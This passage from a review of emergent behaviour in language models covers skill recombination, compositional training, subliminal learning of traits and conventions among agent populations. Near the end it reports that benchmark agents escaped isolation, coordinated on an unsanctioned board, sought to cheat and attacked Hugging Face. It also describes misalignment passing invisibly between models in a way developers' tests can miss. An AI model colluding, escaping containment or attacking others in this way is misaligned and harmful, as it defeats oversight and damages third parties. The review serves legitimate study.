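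An arithmetic example shows why both results make sense. Suppose a model needs a persona level of 3 to fit its training examples. If the experimenter adds 3 from outside, the weights need to supply none, and the persona disappears when the experimenter stops. If the experimenter instead subtracts 2, the weights must supply 5, and that 5 remains afterwards. Nadaf's method avoided this compensation by deleting the whole persona component from the activations at every step, so the model could not fit the examples any better by increasing the persona in its weights.

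## Recombination and transfer: using learned skills in new combinations and settings

Emergent misalignment is an example of transfer, because training in one setting changed the model's behaviour in others. In recombination, a model uses known skills together in a new way. For example, a model that has learned to write limericks and to explain tides might write a good limerick about tides without having seen one. It is hard to be sure that it hasn't seen one, because its training text is too large for anyone to read.

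### Too many combinations to memorise

One way around this is to count. The number of ways to choose five skills from 100 is

(100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) ÷ (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) = 75,287,520

If the training text covered ten million of these combinations, about 87 per cent would be new to the model. Suppose it succeeds on 40 per cent of combinations chosen at random. Combinations it had seen could account for at most 13 of those 40 percentage points, so at least 27 must come from new ones.

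*A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) uses this argument against the view that everything a model does was already somewhere in its training text. The paper also gives a reason to expect success on new combinations. In its theory, each piece of text draws on a few randomly chosen skills, and multiple-choice questions can test whether a model understood the text, such as by asking who feared violence in "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence."

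Part of a model's loss is unavoidable, because people could have continued a text in several ways. The rest roughly halves when the model and its training text both grow tenfold, and Arora and Goyal assume that mistakes on the questions track it. From this they prove that competence at combinations improves almost as fast as competence at single skills. Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023) summarise the result in *Skill-Mix* as a rough rule that a tenfold increase in scale doubles the number of skills a model can combine. Arithmetic makes this plausible. A model that fails at each skill 4 per cent of the time, independently, gets five right together 82 per cent of the time. If its failure rate halves to 2 per cent, it gets ten right together just as often.

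The counting argument doesn't identify which new combinations will work. Nayak and Varshney (2024), in *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus*, propose that if the training text contains enough examples combining skill A with B, and enough combining B with C, the model can combine A with C. Under this rule, as in the percolation model, the ability to combine most pairs appears abruptly once there are enough links between skills. Arora and Goyal's theory has no such transition. The rule would be a useful macro description if it held, but Nayak and Varshney assume it rather than test it.

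### Skill-Mix

Yu and colleagues, including Arora and Goyal, turned the counting argument into a benchmark called Skill-Mix. The model is given several skills chosen at random from a list of 101, along with one of 100 fairly rare topics, and must write a short passage that illustrates all the skills. One task was to write at most two sentences about sewing that used a metaphor, a red herring and modus ponens (reasoning of the form "if P then Q; P; so Q"). The limit is one sentence fewer than the number of skills, so at least two skills must appear in the same sentence.

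GPT-4 graded the passages, and a combination counted as a success if at least one of three attempts earned full marks. A stricter version gave no credit for skills the passage mentioned by name and excluded combinations with any of the 17 most common skills. The table shows GPT-4's own scores.

| Skills combined | Standard score | Strict score | Share of combinations that could be in the training text |
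|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 94% | 95% | All |
| 3 | 68% | 66% | All |
| 4 | 52% | 48% | All |
| 5 | 36% | 12% | At most 7% |
| 6 | 29% | 8% | At most 0.1% |

The last column comes from multiplying frequencies. Yu and colleagues estimated that an average skill on the strict list appears in at most 1.44 per cent of sentences and an average topic in at most 0.22 per cent, in a training text of up to 50 billion sentences. If skills and topics occur independently, the expected number of passages with a particular set of five skills and a topic is at most 0.0144⁵ × 0.0022 × 50 billion = 0.07. With four skills the limit is 4.7, so every combination could have appeared in the training text, and the calculation can't show that any were new. With five skills, at least 5 of GPT-4's 12 points must come from new combinations, and with six skills, nearly all of its 8 points must.

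This is evidence of recombination, but the five-skill result would no longer hold if real combinations were 1.8 times as common as independence implies. That is quite possible, because writers who use one rhetorical device often use others. The six-skill result would hold up to a factor of about 80. Yu and colleagues checked independence only for pairs of skills, and they took their frequencies from RedPajama, a public dataset that may differ from GPT-4's training text.

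The samples were also small. The team started with 100 combinations for each number of skills, and removing the common skills should leave about 39 five-skill combinations and 32 six-skill ones. The strict scores therefore probably rest on about five and three successes, respectively.

Grading is another weak point, since GPT-4 graded its own work. LLaMA-2-70B gave itself full marks on 90 per cent of two-skill combinations, while GPT-4 gave it full marks on only 28 per cent. Yu and colleagues noticed a similar but smaller bias within the GPT family. Using human graders would not clearly solve the problem, because five researchers' grades differed from one another by more than their average differed from GPT-4's grades.

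### Why the ability to combine can arrive late

Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, studied recombination in diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. Their small models drew large or small circles and triangles in red or blue, eight combinations in all. The training images showed large red circles and three variants that each changed one property. A small blue triangle differs from every training image in at least two properties.

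The models drew roughly the right shapes and sizes by the fourth pass through the training data. They took longer to learn blue, probably because most of the training images were red. At around the 20th pass, they could draw blue in combinations that differed from a training image in one feature. The small blue triangle appeared suddenly at around the 40th pass.

Okawa and colleagues explain the delay with a simple formula. If a model has probability p of acquiring each skill at every step and never forgets one, the probability that it has all n skills after t steps is

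(1 − (1 − p)ᵗ)ⁿ

With p = 0.1, this gives:

| Steps | Has one particular skill | Has all five skills |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 41% | 1% |
| 10 | 65% | 12% |
| 20 | 88% | 52% |
| 30 | 96% | 81% |

Progress on the combination is fastest when progress on each single skill is already slowing. Larger combinations don't take much longer. The model is more likely than not to have all five skills after 20 steps, and all ten after 26. Many combinations can therefore become possible at nearly the same time.

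Okawa and colleagues scored each image by multiplying the probabilities that its shape, size and colour were right, so part of the jump comes from the metric, as in the p¹⁰ example. But multiplication suits this task, because a small red triangle is not what the prompt asked for. The components also improved at different rates, and colour, the slowest, held back the combination.

The formula assumes that a model with all the components can combine them. This failed when the only small objects in the training data were blue triangles. When prompted for small circles, the model drew small triangles. Fine-tuning on a missing combination did not solve the problem and sometimes made the model forget what it had learned. This suggests that a description of the training data can help predict failure, because a model is likely to struggle with combinations of properties that never varied separately.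 The simplest remedy is to vary those properties separately from the start of training.

### Composition by reinforcement learning

A passage can contain a metaphor and a red herring without either depending on the other. Combining skills is harder when the output of one is the input to the next. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested this kind of combination with 25 functions that transform strings of letters. One removes repeated neighbouring letters and another reverses the string, so applying them in turn changes "tihess" to "tihes" and then to "sehit". The functions had meaningless names such as func_16, so the model could not guess what they did.

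The experiment had two stages:

1. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solved problems with one function while it could see the function's definition. The team removed the definitions from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on its correct solutions, so that it had to remember what each name meant.
2. The team split the functions into two sets and trained the model further on problems from one set, without showing the definitions. They then tested it on compositions of functions from the other set.

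Three kinds of second-stage training gave very different results:

| Second-stage training | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | Below 25% | Near zero |
| Fine-tuning on the model's own correct solutions to two-function problems | 15% | At most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on two-function problems | 64% | 27% |

The reward depended only on whether the final answer was right. A large improvement required both reinforcement learning and composed problems. The last model also solved about 15 per cent of four-function problems.

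Multiplying the success rates for each function correctly predicts that scores fall as more functions are combined, but it underestimates the fall. Success on 64 per cent of two-function problems corresponds to 80 per cent for each function, which would give 51 per cent on three functions and 41 per cent on four. The actual scores on these longer problems were much lower. One possible reason is that some functions lengthen the string, which makes the later steps harder.

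On five-function problems, the lead of the model trained with reinforcement learning over the original model grew from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024. On problems with one or two functions, extra attempts narrowed the gap. The five-function result counts against some researchers' view that reinforcement learning only makes a model more reliable at producing answers it could already produce. If that were true, giving the original model many attempts should close the gap.

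The ability to compose also transferred to Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. None of the models had reinforcement learning on Countdown. A model that knew the basic skills for both tasks solved about 17 per cent of three-number puzzles. Reinforcement learning on single string functions raised this to about 20 per cent, and reinforcement learning that included composed string problems raised it to 35 per cent. A model that had learned to compose strings but lacked the basic Countdown skills failed completely.

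The trainers rewarded correct answers to two-function problems, so success on other two-function problems is close to what they specified. Success on longer chains of functions and the improvement on Countdown are better candidates for emergence.

### When composition fails

Other experiments show the limits of these findings. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained by reinforcement learning on separate mathematical skills often scored above 69 per cent on each skill, but almost always failed problems that required combining two. Yuan and colleagues attribute such failures to a lack of composed training problems. *Composition-RL* (2026), which tested models of 4 to 30 billion parameters, supports this explanation. Training that included chains of two problems raised accuracy on chains of three from 40 to 69 per cent in the smallest model and from 58 to 78 per cent in the largest. *Compositional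 Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) also reports that training on composed tasks improves the individual skills, but that training on individual skills may not be enough for composed tasks.

But composed problems aren't always necessary or sufficient. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a model trained separately on six kinds of programming task, with no composed examples, could combine the skills. The paper's explanation is that programs can often be combined by merging modules, while mathematical problems may require a new line of reasoning. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning on chains of three to five algebra problems had no effect unless earlier fine-tuning had included chains of two. The paper describes this result as in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result.

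The difference may come from how often each model succeeded before training. Yuan and colleagues had their model try each problem 16 times and discarded problems on which every attempt failed, since these provide no reward to learn from. A model with a 10 per cent chance of success on each attempt will solve 81 per cent of problems at least once in 16 attempts, while a model with a 0.01 per cent chance will solve only 0.16 per cent. Their model could probably solve two-function problems often enough to learn from them, while the other model may have solved chains of three to five functions too rarely. If so, a model's success rate before training should predict whether reinforcement learning can teach it to compose, and a few easier chains should be enough for it to start learning.

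A problem's shape, as well as its length, affects how hard it is for a model to solve. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, represented Countdown solutions as trees. For example, (a + b) × (c + d) is balanced, because each side contains one smaller calculation, while a − (b × (c + d)) is deep and right-heavy. Models trained by reinforcement learning could solve puzzles with unseen tree shapes, but they learned to solve shallow, balanced trees first and remained unreliable on right-heavy ones of the same depth. A forecast based only on the number of steps would miss this difference.

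### Is recombination only interpolation?

Even if the combinations are new, a sceptic could say that the model only interpolates, meaning it estimates the answer from similar cases it has seen. This is a serious objection to many tests. For example, 25 functions form 625 ordered pairs. If researchers hold out a random tenth of them, each function still appears first in about 22 training pairs and second in about 22. Every missing pair has close neighbours, so a model might fill in the gaps without learning a general way to compose functions.

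The experiment by Yuan and colleagues is harder to explain this way, because the second stage never included the tested functions in a composition and never used more than two functions at once. But Llama's earlier training data probably included a lot of computer code with nested functions. Training a network from scratch avoids that problem. *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers* (2023) reports that transformers trained on 30 to 100 compositions of five functions generalised almost perfectly to 3,125 unseen ones when they worked step by step. A transformer trained only on single functions failed, as did LSTMs, an older type of network, so the result depended on both the training examples and the architecture.

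*RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* studies reinforcement learning in a setting where the researchers knew the original training distribution and could check every step. After reinforcement learning, the transformer solved held-out problems that it had rarely solved before, even when given far more attempts.

A more decisive test would train a network from scratch on known data, with some functions excluded from every composition in training. Researchers would test those functions in longer chains and new tree shapes, and compare the network with a program that answers by looking up the most similar training examples. They would then change the meaning of one function by training the network on that function alone. Suppose func_16 used to remove repeated letters and now doubles every letter. If the network applies its functions in sequence, its answers to all compositions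 that include func_16 should change to match, and its other answers should stay the same. If it relies on stored compositions or their neighbours, it should still give many of the old answers.

Recombination by definition uses familiar parts, so a network could pass a test of it without being able to invent a new method. In both *OMEGA* and *RL Grokking Recipe*, accuracy mostly stayed near zero on problems that required a qualitatively new strategy.

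### Subliminal learning

Countdown and string problems have a similar structure, but Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, found transfer between settings with no apparent connection. A "teacher" model that preferred owls generated sequences of numbers, and a "student" model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. Misalignment passed from teacher to student in the same way. Cloud and colleagues report that the transfer happened only when the two models had the same base model. A peer-reviewed version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, appeared in *Nature* in 2026.

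A toy model shows why a shared starting point could matter. The model has two weights, a and b, both initially zero. Its number output is a + b, and its liking for owls is b. Setting b to 1 makes the teacher like owls and also changes its number output to 1. The student starts from the same zeros and learns to match that output. Ordinary training moves both weights equally, to 0.5 each, so the student acquires half of the teacher's liking for owls. If the student had a different base model, its number output might be a − b. Matching an output of 1 would then set a to 0.5 and b to −0.5, and the student would like owls less than before.

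In real models the connection is less reliable. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained student models on 10,000 number sequences, excluding any that contained other text. With LoRA, transfer was usually strongest at an intermediate rank, but the best rank was 8 for a preference for cats and 64 for eagles, and a preference for dolphins didn't transfer. When the team fine-tuned all the weights, the effect disappeared.

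Transfer also depended on the system prompt, the opening instruction given to the model, such as one telling it that it is Qwen. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-7B mentioned wolves after learning from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, compared with a baseline of 8.9 per cent.

| Prompt during fine-tuning | Tested with Qwen prompt | Tested with no system prompt | Tested with ChatGPT prompt |
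|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, rank 32 | 50.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |
| ChatGPT, rank 8 | 0.9% | 13.0% | 97.9% |

Nief and colleagues turned the effect on and off within a single model by changing where they applied the LoRA weights. Applying them only while the model processed the word "Qwen" in the prompt restored most of the trait for cats and eagles, while applying them everywhere except at that word left very little of it. They also cite an experiment by Schrodi and colleagues, who looked for places in the data where teacher and student would predict different tokens. Excluding those tokens from training prevented the transfer.

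These results support the rule that transfer is likely when teacher and student share a base model, the prompt matches the one used in training, and the LoRA rank is neither too low nor too high. The rule predicts failure better than success, since Llama 3.1 showed no transfer and the best rank varied between animals. It is also uncertain whether the phenomenon is an artefact of LoRA. Cloud and colleagues found it in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but they used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose methods are not public. According to Nature Asia, the traits in the original study were simple, such as favourite animals and trees.

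Subliminal learning therefore passes the intervention test in some models, but it persists only under narrow conditions. It can still do harm, because a developer could miss it. A developer who tested the ChatGPT-prompted student with the Qwen prompt would find almost no preference for wolves, while users who ran it with the original prompt would see a strong one. The developer could avoid relying on such a test by choosing a teacher whose base model differs from the student's.

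## Coordination among agents

A student model can pick up its teacher's liking for owls without the two coordinating. Similarly, agents that run on the same model often agree without coordinating. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) describes a game in which Llama-3-70B agents could play any letter of the alphabet. On their first turn, before any contact, they overwhelmingly chose A. They would have agreed just as well if they had no way to communicate.

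Agents coordinate when they produce a joint pattern because each one responds to what the others do. If someone changed the behaviour of a few agents, the rest would behave differently too. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, likewise define emergent behaviour as arising through the interaction of a system's components. They also say that nobody can deduce it from the behaviour of single components, but the working definition does not require this.

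### Comparison data

To show that agents coordinate, researchers need to know what the same agents would do without coordinating. Several comparisons can help:

| Comparison | How to make it | What it means if the real group differs |
|---|---|---|
| Independent runs | Combine agents that had the same model, prompt and task but never met | The pattern needs contact, not just a shared model or prompt |
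| Identical copies | Make every agent follow the same fixed rule | The agents differ in a way that affects the result |
| Shuffled agents | Swap the agents' actions at random within each round | Particular agents keep particular roles |
| Shuffled rounds | Shift one agent's sequence of actions relative to another's | The agents' actions fit together round by round |

Suppose two agents try to make their numbers add up to zero. Over four rounds, agent A plays 4, 3, 5 and 4, while agent B plays −4, −3, −5 and −4. If we swap their numbers at random within each round, every total is still zero, but neither agent is consistently high or low. If we instead move B's sequence forward by one round, so that it reads −3, −5, −4, −4, A stays high and B stays low, but the totals become 1, −2, 1 and 0. The agents therefore had stable roles and also offset each other's numbers in each round.

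### Guessing numbers that add up to a target

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tested coordination in a game that allows almost no communication. Ten agents each name a whole number from 0 to 50, and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. After each round, the agents learn only whether the total was too high or too low. They see their own past guesses but not the others', and they don't know how many agents are playing. Earlier research found that groups of people can reliably solve this game by taking on specialised roles.

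Identical copies usually can't make their guesses add up to the target. Suppose the target is 173 and ten agents all use binary search, each guessing the midpoint of its remaining range and rounding down. They all guess 25 (a total of 250, too high), then 12 (120, too low), 18 (180, too high), 15, 16 and 17 (170, too low). No shared guess can work, because ten equal whole numbers always add up to a multiple of ten. The agents could reach 173 if three guessed 18 and the other seven guessed 17.

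But agents can also hit the target by luck. If each independently picks 17 or 18 with equal probability, exactly three will pick 18 in about 12 per cent of rounds, and the group has a 71 per cent chance of succeeding within ten rounds. Solving the game is therefore weak evidence of coordination. In 7,150 preliminary games with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, randomness seemed to help. Raising the model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its choices are, from 0 to 1 increased the odds of success by about 50 per cent. Each extra group member reduced the odds by about 8 per cent.

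In the main experiment, 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents played under each of three sets of instructions:

- **Plain.** The agents received the rules and advice to use binary search.
- **Persona.** Each agent also received a character, such as a Serbian quantum computing engineer who likes classical music.
- **Persona and thinking about others.** The agents also had to consider what others might guess and what roles they might be playing, and adjust their own guesses to complement the group.

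The success rates under the three instructions did not differ significantly. Riedl therefore looked for differences in how the groups played.

### What the tests found

Riedl calculated the practical synergy score Ψ using the group's error (its total minus the target) as the macro-variable, and compared each group's score with scores from shuffled versions of the same game. About 3.5 per cent of groups had a p-value (the probability of a score at least that high if there were no effect) below 0.05, compared with the roughly 5 per cent expected by chance alone. Taken together, however, the groups scored above their shuffled versions under all three instructions, most clearly under the plain ones. The evidence therefore applies to the games as a whole, and Riedl could rarely use the score to identify a particular group as coordinated.

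The capacity test, which looks for synergy between pairs of agents, was significant in 37 per cent of plain groups, 44 per cent of persona groups and 18 per cent of groups told to think about others. This ranking depended heavily on the analysis. Groups told to think about others showed no sign of synergy (p = 0.991) when Riedl sorted guesses into three size categories instead of two and removed each agent's straight-line trend, but they were the only groups to show it (p = 0.025) when he instead subtracted the behaviour of identical binary-search agents. Riedl considers the second analysis stricter and attributes the null result in the first to sparse data. He may be right, but a finding this sensitive to the baseline needs to be replicated.

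A group could also beat the shuffles described in the appendix just because each agent is conducting its own orderly search. These shuffles move short blocks of rounds together for all ten agents, which disrupts patterns over time but leaves the agents aligned within each round. The identical copies are more informative, but they never break ties at random as real agents can. A better baseline would be simulated agents that use binary search and choose independently between the last two candidates.

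The instructions differed most clearly in their effect on what Riedl calls total stability, the information that three agents' current guesses give about the group's next error, divided by the uncertainty about that error. Total stability was indistinguishable from zero in the plain and persona groups, but clearly positive in groups told to think about others (p = 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁴). But three agents' guesses predicted the error hardly any better than those of the best pair among them. The predictability came mostly from information that the agents shared, as if each had adjusted to the same group signal.

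Riedl describes these groups as settling into a "deep basin of attraction", a state that a system returns to after a disturbance. But nobody disturbed them, so total stability is a result about prediction rather than persistence. An experimenter could test persistence by giving a settled group one round of false feedback, or replacing three of its agents, and checking whether the same pattern returned.

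Agents also developed individual habits, with some consistently guessing higher than others or changing their guesses faster. More groups showed such differences when agents had personas, and still more when agents also had to think about others. The choice and diversity of personas made no difference, so the personas may have served mainly as labels that led identical models to act differently. The instruction to complement the group also specified part of the result, so only the particular division of roles, which no prompt contained, is a candidate for emergence under the working definition.

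### When synergy helps

To test whether synergy helps groups succeed, Riedl measured it over only the first ten rounds and used statistical weights to adjust for the 23 per cent of groups that finished sooner. Groups stop playing once they succeed, so failing groups have more time to develop complicated patterns. Synergy measured over whole games could therefore look harmful even if it helps.

Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success on its own, but their interaction did (β = 0.24, p = 0.014), meaning that the effect of each depended on the level of the other. In a simplified version where neither has any effect alone, raising both from 0 to 1 on the regression's scale multiplies the odds of success by e^0.24 = 1.27, which would raise a group's chance of success from 50 to 56 per cent. Raising only one would leave it at 50 per cent.

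This makes sense for the game, because agents that share information but never differ stay stuck at multiples of ten, while agents that differ without a common aim scatter their guesses. But the result is a correlation, because nobody set a group's synergy directly. Riedl also estimated that the instruction to think about others raised success by 3.4 percentage points through increased synergy, but this effect narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.053).

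Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models, using 100 groups for each instruction. The table shows the share of groups that hit the target.

| Model | Plain | Persona | Persona and thinking about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 14% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53% | 59% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% | 75% | 71% |
| Qwen3 235B | 51% | 71% | 58% |

Personas raised the success rate in every model. Thinking about others added two points in one model and lowered the rate in the other three. Groups of the small Llama model mostly swung between too high and too low. Qwen3 agents got caught in loops of reasoning when, for example, 8 had been too low and 9 too high. They often noticed that the others might be changing their guesses, but could not decide how to respond. Riedl got them to finish more reliably by telling them to repeat their last guess if they caught themselves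 reconsidering more than once.

All these results come from one task, which Riedl chose because it requires agents to differ. They don't show that a team is better than one agent, and Riedl doesn't claim they do. A single agent that controlled the total could find any target from 0 to 500 by binary search in at most nine guesses.

### How naming conventions form

A convention, such as driving on the left, is a choice that everyone in a community makes because they expect the others to make it, although another choice would have worked equally well. Flint Ashery and colleagues studied how populations of agents form conventions. Most experiments used 24 agents, all running on the same model. At each step the program paired two at random, and each chose a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. An agent could see its last five rounds,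 but its prompt mentioned only one other player, not the wider population.

Every population reached agreement on a single letter. Three of the four models did so within 15 population rounds, and Llama-2-70b-Chat took longer. Populations of up to 200 agents also agreed, at a similar speed. A simple mathematical model called the naming game, in which agents keep lists of words and drop the alternatives after a match, closely predicted how the rate of matches rose. The macro description therefore has predictive power, although it treats all letters alike and can't predict which one a population will settle on.

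Independent runs rule out shared preference as the explanation. In a version with only two letters, Q and M, agents with no memory chose each about half the time. The probability that 24 such agents would all choose the same letter by chance is about one in 8.4 million.

### Which name wins

Individual agents' first choices poorly predicted which option became the convention. The table shows how often agents with no memory chose M and how often M became the convention in 40 runs.

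| Model | First choices for M | Runs that M won |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 48.7% | 40 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 50.8% | 40 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 |
| Llama-2-70b | 50.1% | 36 |

Flint Ashery and colleagues call this a collective bias, because it appears in the population although the agents seem neutral when tested alone. The evidence is weakest for Claude, since 40 flips of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as 26 to 14 about 8 per cent of the time.

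The bias comes from how agents respond to mixed experience. After a match, Llama-3.1 agents repeated their letter 99.4 per cent of the time, and after a mismatch they switched 97.3 per cent of the time. If they remembered only their last round, this habit would never lead to agreement, because when an M player meets a Q player, both switch and there is still one of each.

A longer memory ends the deadlock in favour of M. An agent that played M and failed in its only round so far kept M 0.5 per cent of the time, but one that had succeeded before that failure kept M 16 per cent of the time. For agents that played Q, an earlier success raised the rate of keeping Q only from 5 to 6 per cent. By their third round, agents chose M about 56 per cent of the time. More agents then met M players, matched with them and stayed with M.

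These percentages came from testing one agent at a time with different memories. Testing an agent with an empty memory therefore doesn't reveal the collective bias, but the bias can still be derived from individual agents' responses. With two letters and five remembered rounds, there are only 1,024 possible full memories. Someone who knew how the model responds to each of these, and to the shorter memories in the early rounds, could simulate the population without running the language model again. Contact between agents still matters because it determines which memories they have.

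### Did the models already know the game?

In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) object that the models may be repeating material from their training data. They showed the game's rules to 14 models and asked what the setup resembled. Most described it as a coordination game in which the best move after a match is to repeat it, and many predicted that the players would converge. Barrie and Törnberg also consider part of the result trivial, because the simulation's code restricts an agent to the matched word after a success.

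Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, point out that agreement within a pair doesn't explain agreement across a population. If every pair kept its first successful letter, as the models recommended when asked, different pairs would settle on different letters and the population would stay divided. They also asked models whether they were facing one player or a whole population. The models always answered one player, so they could hardly have been following a script for coordinating a population.

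The objection makes it risky to treat these agents as stand-ins for people who have never studied such games, but it is less damaging to the claim that the agents coordinate. Knowledge from training may well explain why an agent repeats a successful letter, but the agents can learn which letter their own population is settling on only from one another. Barrie and Törnberg themselves note that economics students, who have also read about coordination games, reach the predicted outcomes more often than other people.

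### Overturning a convention

Flint Ashery and colleagues also intervened on whole populations. They started with every agent remembering only one letter, then added a committed minority of agents that always played the other letter. They counted the convention as overturned once 95 per cent of recent interactions were matches again. For most models, this had to happen within 30 population rounds.

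An invented example shows why there should be a threshold. Suppose ordinary agents in a large population play whichever letter their partners used in most of the last five rounds. If 10 per cent of the population always plays Q, ordinary agents seldom meet three Q players in five rounds, so only about 1 per cent of them play Q at any time, and the total share of Q settles at 11 per cent. If 20 per cent always play Q, enough ordinary agents switch to raise the share to 25 per cent. Ordinary agents then meet Q more often, so the share climbs to 28 per cent, then 31, and eventually everyone plays Q. Under this rule, the tipping point comes when about 16.5 per cent of the population always plays Q.

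The thresholds for real models varied widely:

| Model | Population | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama-2-70b | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

Laboratory experiments with people had suggested that a convention could be overturned once about 25 per cent of a group was committed to an alternative. In three of the models, M was harder to overturn than Q, which fits the fact that M became the convention more often. Claude's thresholds for M and Q were equal, which fits its weak or absent preference between them. Llama-3.1 populations abandoned Q without any committed agents, so their agreement on Q failed the persistence test. Agreement on M lasted, although each agent remembered only the last five rounds.

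These results are good evidence of interventional leverage. An experimenter who knows the threshold for a given model and convention can predict whether adding five committed agents will change the behaviour of the others. The figures are approximate, because one agent is about 4 per cent of a population of 24, and a smaller minority might succeed given more than 30 rounds. The Llama-3-70B figures aren't directly comparable with the rest, because those agents remembered only three rounds and the team ran each experiment three times instead of ten.

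In all these experiments the agents met at random and chose between arbitrary labels. Flint Ashery and colleagues say the next steps should include realistic social networks, populations that mix different models, and conventions that matter to people, such as norms about gender or race.

### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

Agents have also coordinated when nobody intended them to. In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity benchmark, intending to keep them isolated from one another. Some found a way to communicate, and a large group then attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the episode for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

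About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 joined the attack. These totals alone don't establish coordination. Many of the agents had mistakenly received impossible tasks, and they ran on only a few models, so hundreds of them might have started looking for ways to cheat even if none had found the board.

The content of the messages is much stronger evidence. One agent assigned work to others hundreds of times, and during its active periods it sent about 10 per cent of all assignments on the board. Recipients often passed parts of the work on. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received tasks that began with this agent. The agents developed shared signals such as "HOLD", "VETO" and "STOP" to manage the work. Some ran experiments that put their own tasks at risk to gather information for the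 group. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents reached milestones they could not have reached alone.

Riedl had to infer coordination in the guessing game from statistics, but here investigators could follow a request from one agent to another and see what the recipient did with it. However, the record omits a small part of the communication, and it is so large that the investigators relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to analyse it. The analysis also covers only agents that used the board, so it does not compare them with agents that never found it.

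As a single uncontrolled event, the episode can't pass the tests in the working definition:

- **Persistence.** New agents joined over several days while the collective projects continued, which is suggestive. But many agents' runs ended early on 12 July, and activity on the board had dropped sharply by the end of the next day. Nobody knows how long the organisation would have lasted otherwise, or whether another set of agents would form a similar one.
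- **Prediction.** Nobody wrote down a forecast based on the group's structure before the outcome. An account fitted afterwards to one event has no new cases on which it could fail.
- **Intervention.** Nobody removed the coordinator at a chosen moment while leaving everything else alone. Other agents might have taken over its work within minutes, or the projects might have stalled.

It is also unclear how much of the behaviour came from the agents' training. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigations of such incidents to establish whether copies of a model colluded and whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour. A controlled experiment could give groups of agents harmless tasks in a properly sealed environment. Researchers would give a message board to half the groups, chosen at random, and later remove the busiest coordinator from half of those. If the remaining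 agents divided up the work again, the organisation would have persisted without the agent that seemed to run it.
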